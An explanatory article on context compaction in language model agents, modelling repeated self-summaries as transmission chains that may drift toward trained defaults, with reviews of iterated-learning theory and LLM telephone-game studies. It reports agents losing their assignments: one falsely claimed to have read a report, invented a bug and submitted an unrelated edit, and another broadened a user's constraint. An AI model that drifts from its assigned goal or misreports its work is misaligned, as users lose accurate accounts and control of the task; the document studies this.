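# Repeated self-summarization in language model agents and convergence toward attractor states

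## How a language model agent rewrites its own memory

A language model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions specified in the model's output. Some agents run for hours or days. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs long enough has to shorten the record of what it has done. Usually the model writes a summary and the agent continues from that. In a long run this happens many times, and every summary after the first draws on an earlier one.

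A chain of self-summaries may move toward an attractor, a state that chains approach from many different starting points. If the attractor consists of habits the model acquired in training, those habits could slowly displace the user's original instructions. This would be goal drift, an unauthorized change over time in the objective an agent pursues. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the agent rewrites its memory.

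### Agents, harnesses and context windows

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces another sequence. It keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its prompts, runs its tools and manages its history.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

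The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply the history each time, and the history grows with every step. The context window limits how long it can get. This window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time, and for Codex it covers both what the model reads and what it writes in a call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers a single message, but a few calls can also be enough to make the history too long. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in one file. The agent reads the file, patches a line and runs the tests, and the test output alone pushes the history over the threshold.

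Agents often shorten their history well before the context window is full, because models reason less well over long inputs even when all the relevant information is still there. Engineers call this decline context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy drops of 14 to 85 percent and notes that Anthropic recommends shortening the history at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

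### One compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces an agent's earlier history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. It is called self-summarization when the model doing the task writes the shorter version itself. Codex is a good example because OpenAI publishes the harness's code, and *Codex compression/compaction* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) traces the procedure through that code as of March 2026. The procedure described below is the one Codex uses with models from companies other than OpenAI.

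By default, the harness summarizes the conversation once it fills 90 percent of the context window, or 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. A user can lower this threshold but cannot raise it. The harness checks the token count before processing a new user message, and again in the middle of a task when the model has more tool calls to make.

Next, the harness adds a message to the end of the history and sends everything to the same model. The main instruction in the message is "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task." The message then lists what the summary should cover: progress and key decisions, important context (including constraints and user preferences), remaining steps, and any data or references still needed. The list has no separate entry for the original task. If the history is too long for this call, the harness deletes the oldest items one by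 one until the call fits, so those items are left out of the summary.

Once the model has returned the summary, the harness discards the model's earlier replies, the tool calls and the tool outputs. It builds a new history from the user's own messages, word for word, and the summary. It presents the summary as a message from the user, with a fixed preface stating that another language model started on the problem and left this account of its thinking. The harness also adds current details of the environment, such as the working directory and the permissions. The agent then makes its next call.

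The harness keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's messages, starting with the newest and working backward. This is presumably enough to keep the first request intact in most sessions, but if the user pastes in many long documents, the harness drops that request before any other message.

During a second compaction, the harness copies user messages word for word but leaves out the old summary, which it recognizes by its preface. The model reads the old summary while writing the new one, and the old summary's contents can carry over only in this way. Codex displays a warning that long threads and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

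The procedure is harder to inspect with OpenAI's models. The harness sends the conversation to a dedicated service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this list can include some earlier items unchanged, while the rest of the agent's state is carried in an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. An outsider can judge what survived only by observing what the agent does next.

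### A chain of one agent's successive states

A little notation helps here. Write S(n) for the agent's memory after n compactions, E(n) for the new events since then, and C for the model's rewrite. Then

S(n+1) = C(S(n), E(n))

S(0) is whatever the agent started with, including the user's request. C covers the model, the compaction prompt and any rules in the harness about what to copy, and it normally stays the same throughout a run. The same history can still yield different summaries, because the model samples its words.

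The memory after three compactions is S(3) = C(C(C(S(0), E(0)), E(1)), E(2)). By then the opening request has passed through three rewrites and the latest tool output through only one. As an illustration, if each rewrite had a 95 percent chance of keeping a given detail, independently of earlier rewrites, the chance that the detail remained after ten rewrites would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Real retention (the share of instructions or facts still present after a rewrite) need not follow this rule, because a detail that gets through one rewrite may end up in a prominent place and then get through all the later ones.

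Tirmazi and colleagues argue that a single compaction is the best case for an agent, since each later compaction works on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more. Even one compaction can discard a lot. When they gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the result would be used only to check whether a given item was on the list, the answers were wrong nearly as often as random guesses. The test is artificial, since prose is a poor format for such a list, but a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors at the same size.

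The argument that information can only shrink applies to the summary alone. An agent can also recover a lost fact through E(n) by rereading a file or rerunning a test. This helps less with instructions, because a rule that a user typed into the conversation may not be in any file. An agent also may not look for what it has lost. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed runs in which the agent could have recovered the missing information with ordinary tools but had no signal that anything was missing.

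A long run is therefore a transmission chain, a sequence in which each participant receives only what the previous one produced. The participants are successive states of one agent, rather than different people as in the game of telephone. When the agent writes S(n+1), its context contains S(n) but not the events that S(n) replaced. It then continues with only S(n+1) and whatever the harness copied. The Codex prompt describes the reader of the summary as a different model, which is fair with respect to memory, even though the weights are identical.

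An agent's chain of summaries differs from a game of telephone in two ways. New events arrive at every link, so the agent is not passing along one fixed message. All the participants also have the same dispositions, so whatever C tends to leave out, it tends to leave out every time. In a line of people, one person may habitually leave out numbers while another habitually remembers them.

### Where designs differ

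The most important difference between harnesses is whether they rewrite the original task prompt along with the rest of the context. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), which trains models to write better summaries, leaves the prompt unchanged. After each compaction, the agent's context consists of the original task prompt, the new summary and the most recent step of the work. The task prompt then serves as an anchor, a statement of the goal or role that the harness supplies again from outside the rewriting loop. Codex does something similar for long jobs with its /goal command, which makes the harness insert a prompt containing the goal each time the agent continues, until the model reports that it has achieved the goal, according to AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), an account of a talk by Dominik Kundel.

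Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a process in which Claude writes a summary once the input passes a set length. On later requests, the service drops every message that came before the summary. If one of those messages stated the task, Claude then has only the summary's version of it. A developer can pause the process and put chosen messages back. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a newer version that can keep the last few turns word for word, but the summary still replaces the earlier ones.

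| System | Default trigger | What stays word for word | What carries the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with other companies' models (sam-saffron-jarvis) | 90 percent of the context window | The user's latest messages, up to 20,000 tokens | A readable summary |
| OpenAI's compaction service (OpenAI) | A token threshold the developer sets | Possibly some earlier items | An encrypted item |
| Claude with threshold compaction (Anthropic) | 150,000 tokens | No earlier messages, unless the developer puts them back | A readable summary |
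| Research agent of Jiang and colleagues | A working limit of 32,000 tokens | The original task prompt and the last step | A readable summary |

Whether an agent keeps an instruction therefore depends partly on where the instruction appears. The harness places the system prompt, a block of standing text, at the start of every call, so a rule there remains even if a summary omits it. A rule that the user adds partway through a conversation usually remains only if the summary includes it, except in harnesses that copy user messages, as Codex does.

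Compaction prompts also differ in whether they mention the user's constraints. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), a comparison of coding agents, reproduces prompts from Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code (the last by way of a user forum), and all of them mention constraints. The default prompt in Anthropic's guide suggests recording the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned. It doesn't mention constraints, but it lets the model add whatever else it judges helpful.

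Another choice is whether to update a running summary or summarize the full record each time. The record usually still exists. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that compaction changes only what the model sees, while the agent retains all the messages. If C read the whole record at every compaction, there would be no chain of summaries, and every fact would be only one rewrite away from its source. But this would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that in a session of 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5, generating a fresh summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every query. The deployed agents they examined all build each summary on the previous one.

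Yang and colleagues found a way to return to the record with less computation. Their method scores old messages by how much attention the model gave them earlier and by their overlap with the new request, then copies the best ones into the context without writing a summary. A message that one selection leaves out can come back later, and with one model this happened at 70 percent of the transitions between user requests. Copying also keeps the original wording of every instruction it selects, which paraphrasing may change, though it can still leave an instruction out.

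Finally, memory can end with a session or persist across sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes memory within a task from memory that carries over between tasks. Some agents save notes to files and read them at the start of the next task. Some also consolidate their memory, rewriting stored memories from many episodes into shorter general notes. The same equation describes consolidation, with S as the stored notes and E as the latest episode. The survey splits C into two operations, extracting useful material from new events and merging it with existing memory. This chain of rewrites can continue for months after the conversation in which a user first stated a preference.

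### What a rewrite can change

Compaction does not change the model's weights, so it leaves the model's trained defaults in place. A trained default is how the model behaves without contrary instructions in its context. A user who asks for answers in French or forbids changes to a database may be overriding a default, and the override lasts only while the instruction remains in the context in some form.

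A rewrite can lose the task itself. In one failure that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent was supposed to analyze a reported software problem without implementing anything. A version of their selector that gave user messages no special protection kept 215 characters of the agent's own preamble and dropped the 9,116-character assignment. The agent then claimed to have read the report, invented a bug in a command that did not exist, spent about twenty steps searching for nonexistent files, and submitted an unrelated edit.

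A summary can also leave the task roughly intact but change its side constraints, which are the user's standing instructions about how the task may be done. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them alone in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent complied, and the tests failed. Its behavior would not have looked odd to the agent itself, because every later step was consistent with the faulty summary.

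Codex's system prompt gives the model the role of a coding agent on the user's computer, and the harness repeats this at every call. A user may also assign a role in conversation, such as bargaining for a seller, and that role has to be preserved in the summary. The compaction prompt may also influence the role the agent speaks from. The preface in Codex attributes the earlier work to another model, whereas Anthropic's default prompt is written as though the same model wrote the transcript and will continue it.

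If such losses were close to random, ten agents with ten different assignments would lose different things and stay unlike one another. If the losses favor trained defaults, the ten agents should grow more alike. Chen and colleagues classified about 90 percent of the compaction failures in their coding and browsing runs as omissions, but that figure does not show what replaces the omitted instructions. The summaries themselves might favor the defaults, if the model drops unusual instructions more readily than ordinary ones. The model might also drop instructions with no preference and still end up at its defaults, since a default is what it does when no instruction overrides it. The agent with the imaginary bug fits neither explanation very well, because it made up a new assignment from the scraps that remained.

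## Why repeated copying can converge on the copier's biases

Psychologists studied chains of rewrites long before language models existed. In the experiments in Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), one person read a story or looked at a drawing and reproduced it from memory. The next person saw only that reproduction and made another, and so on. Over ten such steps, an owl-like Egyptian hieroglyph became a small cat. Bartlett held that a story passing through a group eventually settles into a conventional form, which differs depending on the group retelling it.

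Bartlett's materials and experimental conditions made changes more likely. The stories, such as "The War of the Ghosts", came from cultures unfamiliar to the participants, and Bartlett admitted that the conditions encouraged people to shorten them. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that later textbook writers, and at times Bartlett himself, drew too strong a conclusion from the results. According to Bartlett's theory, people alter material that clashes with their expectations but largely preserve material that fits. By the same reasoning, an agent's instructions might remain intact through many summaries if its assignment is ordinary.

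An agent that repeatedly summarizes its own history has no memory of the original unless the harness copied it. In this respect, it is more like a line of people passing on a story than one person recalling the story many times, because that person still has some memory of the original at each attempt. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) found that passing material from person to person led to more forgetting, and to more distortion relative to what people recalled correctly, than having one person recall it repeatedly.

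### Cultural attractors

In the 1990s the anthropologist Dan Sperber built cultural attraction theory on a similar idea. People rarely copy a story or a skill exactly. They rebuild it from what they have observed and what they already know. If many people rebuild it in similar ways, the versions cluster around certain forms, which Sperber called attractors. A folk tale can then stay recognizable for generations even if no two people tell it in the same words.

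An attractor in this sense is a statistical pattern and does not itself cause convergence. Its causes can lie outside people's memories. Olivier Morin, who also works on the theory, cites the Manchu braid, which the Qing dynasty forced its subjects to wear under threat of death. Physical surroundings also matter, since people without clay cannot make clay tablets.

Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers use "attractor" to mean four things: a tendency of individuals to transform what they receive in a patterned way, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more common, and the equilibrium at which a population settles. These often coincide in simple models, but they can differ. Buskell's example is a model by Sperber and Nicolas Claidière in which each new generation learns how many cigarettes to smoke a day, from none to thirty. Learners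 tend to adjust what they see toward five or twenty-five. If they pick role models at random, the population ends up clustered around those two numbers. If they strongly prefer role models who smoke ten, it clusters around ten, even though they still tend to adjust toward five or twenty-five.

A model's rewriting habits may not predict where an agent ends up if the harness keeps putting the original task back. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses the equilibrium meaning of "attractor" for chains of language models, partly to avoid assuming that such models have priors in the way people do. The best-known mathematical account of these chains makes that assumption, which lets it predict where a chain will settle.

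### The iterated learning theorem

A prior is what a learner expects before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence to give the learner's updated probabilities, called the posterior. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of a listener who hears that someone bought a "bear", or possibly a "pear", at the farmers' market. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (a score of 1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8). But people are much more likely to buy pears than bears there, so the listener gives "pear" a prior of 0.9 and "bear" a prior of 0.1. Multiplying each score by its prior gives 0.72 for "pear" and 0.1 for "bear", so the posterior probability of "pear" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.1), or about 88 percent.

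Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled a chain of learners in which each listener becomes the next speaker. Each learner receives data d, such as a set of sentences, from the previous learner. It computes the posterior probability of every hypothesis h that could explain the data, such as every possible language, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities (sampling from the posterior). It then uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. All the learners share one prior and one way of producing data.

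As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches the prior probability of h, whatever the first learner believed. To see why, suppose that the current learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, so that the data follow P(d), their average probability under the prior. Then, summing over all possible data,

P(next learner holds h) = Σ P(h | d) P(d)

= Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

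The second line uses Bayes' rule and the fact that the probabilities P(d | h) sum to 1. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution: a chain that reaches it stays there. The chain converges to it from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle through them with a fixed period. Informally, this happens because the prior influences every step, while the original data enter only at the start.

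Researchers such as Simon Kirby had argued that regular structure survives in language because children hear only a sample of it, a limit known as a bottleneck, and can learn regular structure from a small sample. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain can favor a structure without any bottleneck. They simulated learners choosing among 4 compositional languages, in which parts of an utterance correspond to parts of its meaning, and 256 languages that pair utterances and meanings arbitrarily. Compositional languages were common when the prior gave them half the total probability and rare when it gave them 1 percent. These long-run frequencies were the same whether each learner saw one example or ten, though chains with more examples changed more slowly. If agents met the theorem's conditions, a fuller summary would slow drift but not change its long-run result.

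Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, whether or not the reason is innate. For an agent, the prior would reflect both training and any instructions that stay in place throughout the run. A system prompt, for example, can shift it toward the assigned goal, so the prior can differ from the trained default.

Learning a language is also an imperfect analogy for summarizing. *How Memory Biases Affect Information Transmission* (Xu and Griffiths, 2008) analyzes a closer case, in which each person in a chain tries to reconstruct an item from memory instead of inferring a rule behind it. The analysis and two experiments with simple one-dimensional stimuli support the idea that the reconstructions come to reflect the biases of memory.

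### An example with two goals

Suppose a user assigns an agent goal B, but the model's prior puts probability 0.9 on its default, goal A, and 0.1 on goal B. Each summary identifies the agent's current goal correctly with probability 0.95. After each compaction, the agent samples its goal from the posterior given the summary.

If the summary signals B, the posterior probability of B is

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.679

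If it signals A, the same calculation gives 0.006. An agent pursuing B still pursues B after one round with probability 0.95 × 0.679 + 0.05 × 0.006, or about 64 percent. An agent pursuing A switches to B with probability 0.05 × 0.679 + 0.95 × 0.006, or about 4 percent.

The difference between these two probabilities, about 0.605, sets the speed of the chain. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the prior by that number, so the chance that the agent holds B after n rounds is

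p(n) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.605^n

This is about 17 percent after five rounds and 11 percent after ten. The limit is 10 percent, the prior probability of B.

If summaries are correct 99.9 percent of the time, the limit is still 10 percent, but the multiplier rises to 0.989 and the chance of B after ten rounds is about 91 percent. That chance takes about 63 rounds to move halfway to the prior. In most real sessions, how fast a chain like this converges would matter much more than its limit.

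The limit describes a large group of chains, and any single chain keeps switching between A and B. With the less accurate summaries, an agent that switches to A stays there for about 25 rounds on average, then switches to B for about three. So a chain can converge on the prior without any agent settling permanently on the default, and a tenth of a large group of agents would still be pursuing B at any given time.

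### What an anchor does to the limit

Now suppose that after each round the harness restores goal B with probability r. This is a crude model of an anchor. Write b for the prior probability of B and λ for the multiplier. Then

p(n+1) = r + (1 − r)[b + λ(p(n) − b)]

At the limit L, another round changes nothing. Setting both p(n+1) and p(n) equal to L and solving gives

L = b + r(1 − b) / [1 − (1 − r)λ]

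The last term is positive whenever r is above zero and b is below 1, so any anchor that keeps operating, even rarely, raises the limit above the prior. The anchor also speeds up convergence, because it reduces the multiplier from λ to (1 − r)λ. With r = 0.2 and the less accurate summaries, the limit is about 45 percent. It is about 31 percent if measured just after a rewrite, before the harness can restore the goal.

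An anchor also makes summary accuracy matter in the long run. Without one, more accurate summaries only delay convergence. With r = 0.2, raising the accuracy from 95 to 99.9 percent lifts the limit from 45 to 96 percent, because the goal then usually survives until the next restoration.

| Chance that the agent holds goal B | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent accuracy, no anchor | 64% | 17% | 11% | 10% |
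| 99.9 percent accuracy, no anchor | 99% | 95% | 91% | 10% |
| 95 percent accuracy, r = 0.2 | 72% | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| 99.9 percent accuracy, r = 0.2 | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% |

Timing also has some effect. If the harness restores the goal after every fifth round, instead of with a one-in-five chance each round, the chance of B falls to 17 percent before each restoration and then returns to 100 percent. With the less accurate summaries, it averages about 52 percent over the cycle, compared with 45 percent under random restoration, because a fixed schedule avoids the long gaps that random timing sometimes produces.

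### Lost information and the direction of drift

Information theory has a formal version of the rule that a chain without outside sources can only lose information: the data-processing inequality. Let X be the original instruction, and suppose that summary S(n+1) depends on X only through the summary before it, S(n). Then

I(X; S(n+1)) ≤ I(X; S(n))

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. To prove it, consider how much the two summaries together reveal about X. The later one adds nothing to the earlier one, so together they reveal exactly as much as S(n) does alone. But together they must reveal at least as much as S(n+1) does alone, so S(n+1) cannot reveal more than S(n).

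In the example with two goals and 95 percent accuracy, suppose the user chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin, so the choice contains one bit of information. After one round, the agent's goal contains about 0.34 bits of information about that choice, and after five rounds about 0.01. Some agents return to B after losing it, but only by chance. After ten rounds, 10.6 percent of agents that started with B hold B, compared with 9.9 percent of those that started with A.

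The inequality does not determine which distribution the chain converges to. If the prior favored B by 0.9 to 0.1, the multiplier would still be 0.605 and the chain would lose information about the coin toss at the same rate, but 90 percent of agents would end up with B. Evidence that an agent has forgotten its instructions is therefore not evidence that it is moving toward its trained defaults.

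The chain favors A because B switches to A at a higher rate than A switches to B. Griffiths and Kalish note that, for any chain with two states, the long-run share of B is the rate of switching from A to B divided by the sum of the switching rates in both directions. In the example, that is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.355), or 10 percent. The same imbalance can arise without Bayesian inference. If an agent took every summary at face value, but its summaries turned B, the unusual goal, into A 5 percent of the time and A into B only 0.5 percent of the time, its long-run share of B would be about 9 percent. To detect a pull toward a default, an experimenter therefore needs to start some chains at the default and measure how often they leave it.

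### How well agents fit the assumptions

The theorem assumes that learners sample from the posterior. An agent might instead adopt whichever goal is more likely given the summary. With 95 percent accuracy, B is more likely than A after a summary that indicates B (0.679 against 0.321), so this agent always follows the summary. It is as likely to mistake A for B as B for A, and the chance that it holds B falls to 80 percent after five rounds, 67 percent after ten and eventually 50 percent. The prior does not affect that result. But if accuracy dropped below 90 percent, A would be more likely even after a summary that indicates B, and the agent would switch to A after the first compaction and stay there.

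Griffiths and Kalish also consider data that fit both hypotheses equally well. For an agent, this would be a summary that does not mention the goal. Given such a summary, an agent that picks the likeliest goal always chooses A, its default. If 5 percent of summaries omit the goal and the rest state it correctly, B has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten rounds. Once the agent switches to A, it never returns to B, because summaries written during work on A either state A or omit the goal. The agent therefore always ends up at A eventually, so it favors A more strongly than its prior does. An agent that sampled a goal instead would still hold B in a tenth of cases in the long run.

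It is unclear which kind of learner a language model resembles. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used chains of guesses to estimate GPT-4's priors, assuming that the model approximates Bayesian inference when it uses evidence in its prompt. In one task the model saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the results of 100 more, and its prediction determined the odds for the next ten flips. The chains drifted toward coins that almost always landed heads or almost always landed tails.

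Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no such prior could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model predicts the proportion it has just seen, so after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 percent heads. The next ten flips use that probability but vary by chance, so the next prediction varies too. Eventually a set comes up all heads or all tails, and every later set is the same. A chain that starts with seven heads has a 70 percent chance of ending at all heads. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior" and recommend starting chains from different points to see whether they end in the same place.

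Their tests used models from 2024 and gave mixed results. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini's final results depended on the start in the way this account predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start. When asked how long a man of a given age would live, every model converged regardless of the start. Whether a chain of summaries behaves like a chain of samplers may depend on the task as much as on the model.

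A goal also differs from a hypothesis because developers train models to follow explicit instructions, even unusual ones. In the two-goal example, an agent that reads a summary correctly signaling B still adopts A about a third of the time, and these cases make up about 86 percent of the first-round losses. That is reasonable for someone guessing at a word in a noisy market, but much less plausible for a model that has just read "the user wants the report in French". The calculation fits better where the summary is vague or the agent has to infer the goal from scattered remarks about the work. There may also be far more than two candidate goals, and the prior might then favor one that resembles neither the assignment nor the usual default.

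Even a sampling agent will not converge to its prior if it misjudges how reliable its summaries are. The proof assumes that each learner knows how the previous one produced the data. If the summaries are right 95 percent of the time but the agent treats them as right 99.9 percent of the time, the long-run share of B is about 46 percent instead of the prior's 10 percent. Trusting its summaries too much makes the agent slower to abandon an unusual goal but also quicker to accept a wrong one.

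Word-for-word copying removes the drift. If goals A and B can never turn into each other, both are what Griffiths and Kalish call sinks, states that a chain enters and never leaves. The starting point then determines the outcome, and the prior has no effect. A harness that always copies the user's request makes that request a sink, however the rest of the summary changes.

Finally, real agents keep receiving new information. Suppose that at every round the agent also sees an independent clue to its original assignment, such as a follow-up message from the user, which is right 90 percent of the time. If the agent samples, and weighs the clue correctly, the long-run share of B rises from 10 to about 34 percent. A clue that is right only 60 percent of the time raises it to 11 percent.

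Much of what an agent sees, however, comes from its own work. An agent that has drifted to goal A will write files and run tests for goal A, and at the next compaction these become further evidence that A was the original goal. In the theorem's terms, the current hypothesis has produced more data, so the chain changes goals less often but still converges to the prior.

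## What happens to text passed along chains of language models

Researchers can run chains of language models and measure the texts that come out without settling whether the models reason like Bayesians. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did this early on, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). According to Perez and colleagues' summary, the chains showed biases that psychologists had already found in people. They favored gender stereotypes and information about social life, threats and biology, and they often kept negative information over positive.

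Perez and colleagues went on to test whether such chains have attractors.

### A telephone game with six models

Each chain began with one of 20 texts written by people: five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. A model received the text with an instruction to rephrase it without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. A fresh instance of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. There were five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800.

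Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is the estimated probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, and positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters.

One starting text was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had sneered at the writer's service. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times in succession, it was a short, civil note ending a friendship over the recipient's accusations and remarks about Vietnam. The insults and quotations were gone, but the quarrel was still recognizable. When GPT-3.5 instead wrote a new text inspired by the previous one at each step, the chain ended with general advice about forming genuine connections. When it continued the previous text at each step, the chain ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

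The first step often poorly predicted the later ones. In most conditions, scores after many generations were distributed differently from scores after one, though this was less common for rephrasing. With one starting text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic.

### Attractor position and strength

To locate an attractor, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

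final = I + s × initial

where I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chains preserve the property on average. If s is 0, every chain is expected to end at the same value, wherever it started. The attractor's position is the score that the line maps to itself. Setting final and initial both equal to x gives x = I + sx, so

position = I / (1 − s)

The strength is 1 − s, the share of the distance to the attractor that disappears over 50 generations.

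Suppose the fitted line for difficulty is final = 6 + 0.4 × initial. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and its position is 6 / 0.6 = 10. A text that starts at 20 should reach 14 after 50 generations. If the same line applies to each later set of 50, the text should reach 11.6 after 100 generations and about 10.6 after 150. A text that starts at 5 should rise to 8 after 50 generations and 9.2 after 100.

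Open-ended tasks had stronger attractors. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The estimated difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was between 0.22 and 0.42. Because these tasks differ in more than the freedom they allow, Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length.

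Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties, with a strength 0.24 to 0.47 higher than for length. Toxicity scores soon clustered tightly near zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B tended to lengthen them.

Perez and colleagues also compared two base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity, although that attractor hardly moved. Further training can therefore change where a chain goes, as one would expect if attractors reflect trained defaults. But the base models already had attractors, and two pairs of models are a small sample.

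### Could measurement noise look like attraction?

All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition is easy to meet, because any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, and noise alone can push a slope below 1.

The scores for positivity and difficulty depend on particular words, so two faithful paraphrases of a text can score differently. Suppose that rephrasing never changes a text's underlying difficulty, but a fifth of the variation in starting scores comes from incidental wording that the model changes at random at every step. Texts that start with unusually high or low scores will then tend to score closer to the average later. The fitted slope will be about 0.8, and the method will show an attractor of strength 0.2 near the average score, even though the chains are not moving toward anything. Adding more texts, as Perez and colleagues did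 when they ran a check with 100, makes the slope more precise but does not remove this bias.

Noise and attraction have different effects over time. In the noise example, the slope is 0.8 after one generation and still 0.8 after fifty, and the scores stay as spread out as before. Attraction accumulates, so the slope keeps falling and the scores bunch together. Noise therefore doesn't easily explain the collapse of toxicity toward zero, or the many cases in which the distribution kept changing after the first generation. Perez and colleagues also estimated attractors from the first ten generations and found that the scores at generation 50 had moved in the predicted directions. The evidence is weakest for properties such as positivity under rephrasing, where the initial distribution stayed largely intact and a slope slightly below one could be mostly due to noise.

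Fitting a straight line can also miss multiple attractors. With both Llama models, the texts' positivity ended up in two clusters. The formula still gives a single position, which may lie between the clusters, where few texts end up.

A cleaner test starts with texts that differ in a known way. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The wording ranged from describing the claims as speculative to describing them as biological certainties. They then used Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass each text along 100 separate chains of 100 steps, with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

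On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the ten texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The variance between them fell by 98.5 percent, which corresponds to a strength of at least 0.88 on the measure of Perez and colleagues. Scoring noise could explain this drop only if it had caused almost all the initial differences, but the texts were written to differ. The texts that began as assertive still ended slightly higher on average (4.54) than those that began as hedged (4.29).

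### Chains that settle without becoming alike

A chain can also stop producing new wording while keeping its own subject. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences and paragraphs for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers had expected the wording to become increasingly varied.

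The paraphrasing task itself encourages chains to alternate between two versions. The model has to return something different from its input, so it replaces version A with its preferred alternative, B. When it then has to paraphrase B, A is again a valid answer and often a likely one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required its output to differ from both texts, the chains settled into a cycle of three.

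Wang and colleagues' periodicity score is one minus the average edit distance between each text and the text two rounds before. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, while an ordinary single paraphrase would score about 0.32 against its source. The score cannot distinguish a two-step cycle from a text that has stopped changing, since both would score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds showed that the texts were alternating. They also found high scores in round-trip translation, but that task alternates between languages by design, so the result mainly shows that the text in each language becomes stable.

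The cycles persisted even when the researchers switched prompts or models at random between rounds. Replacing 5 percent of each text with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycles were stable partly because the procedure kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases in every round. Choosing a candidate at random weakened them.

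A newer model settled even faster on a different task. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 scientific abstracts over ten rounds while preserving every claim, method and number. At temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from word choice, the first round changed about 6 percent of the text. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, all the abstracts became nearly stable, but 44 percent still changed slightly in the last round. A revision, unlike a paraphrase, can leave a text unchanged, which may be why these chains reached fixed points instead of cycles.

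Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the versions of ten of the abstracts and rated all ten as having kept their meaning. This was a small check by a single model, which could have missed subtle changes. Still, the abstracts did not change subject. The model that wrote the versions tended toward a certain style but could express many different contents in it.

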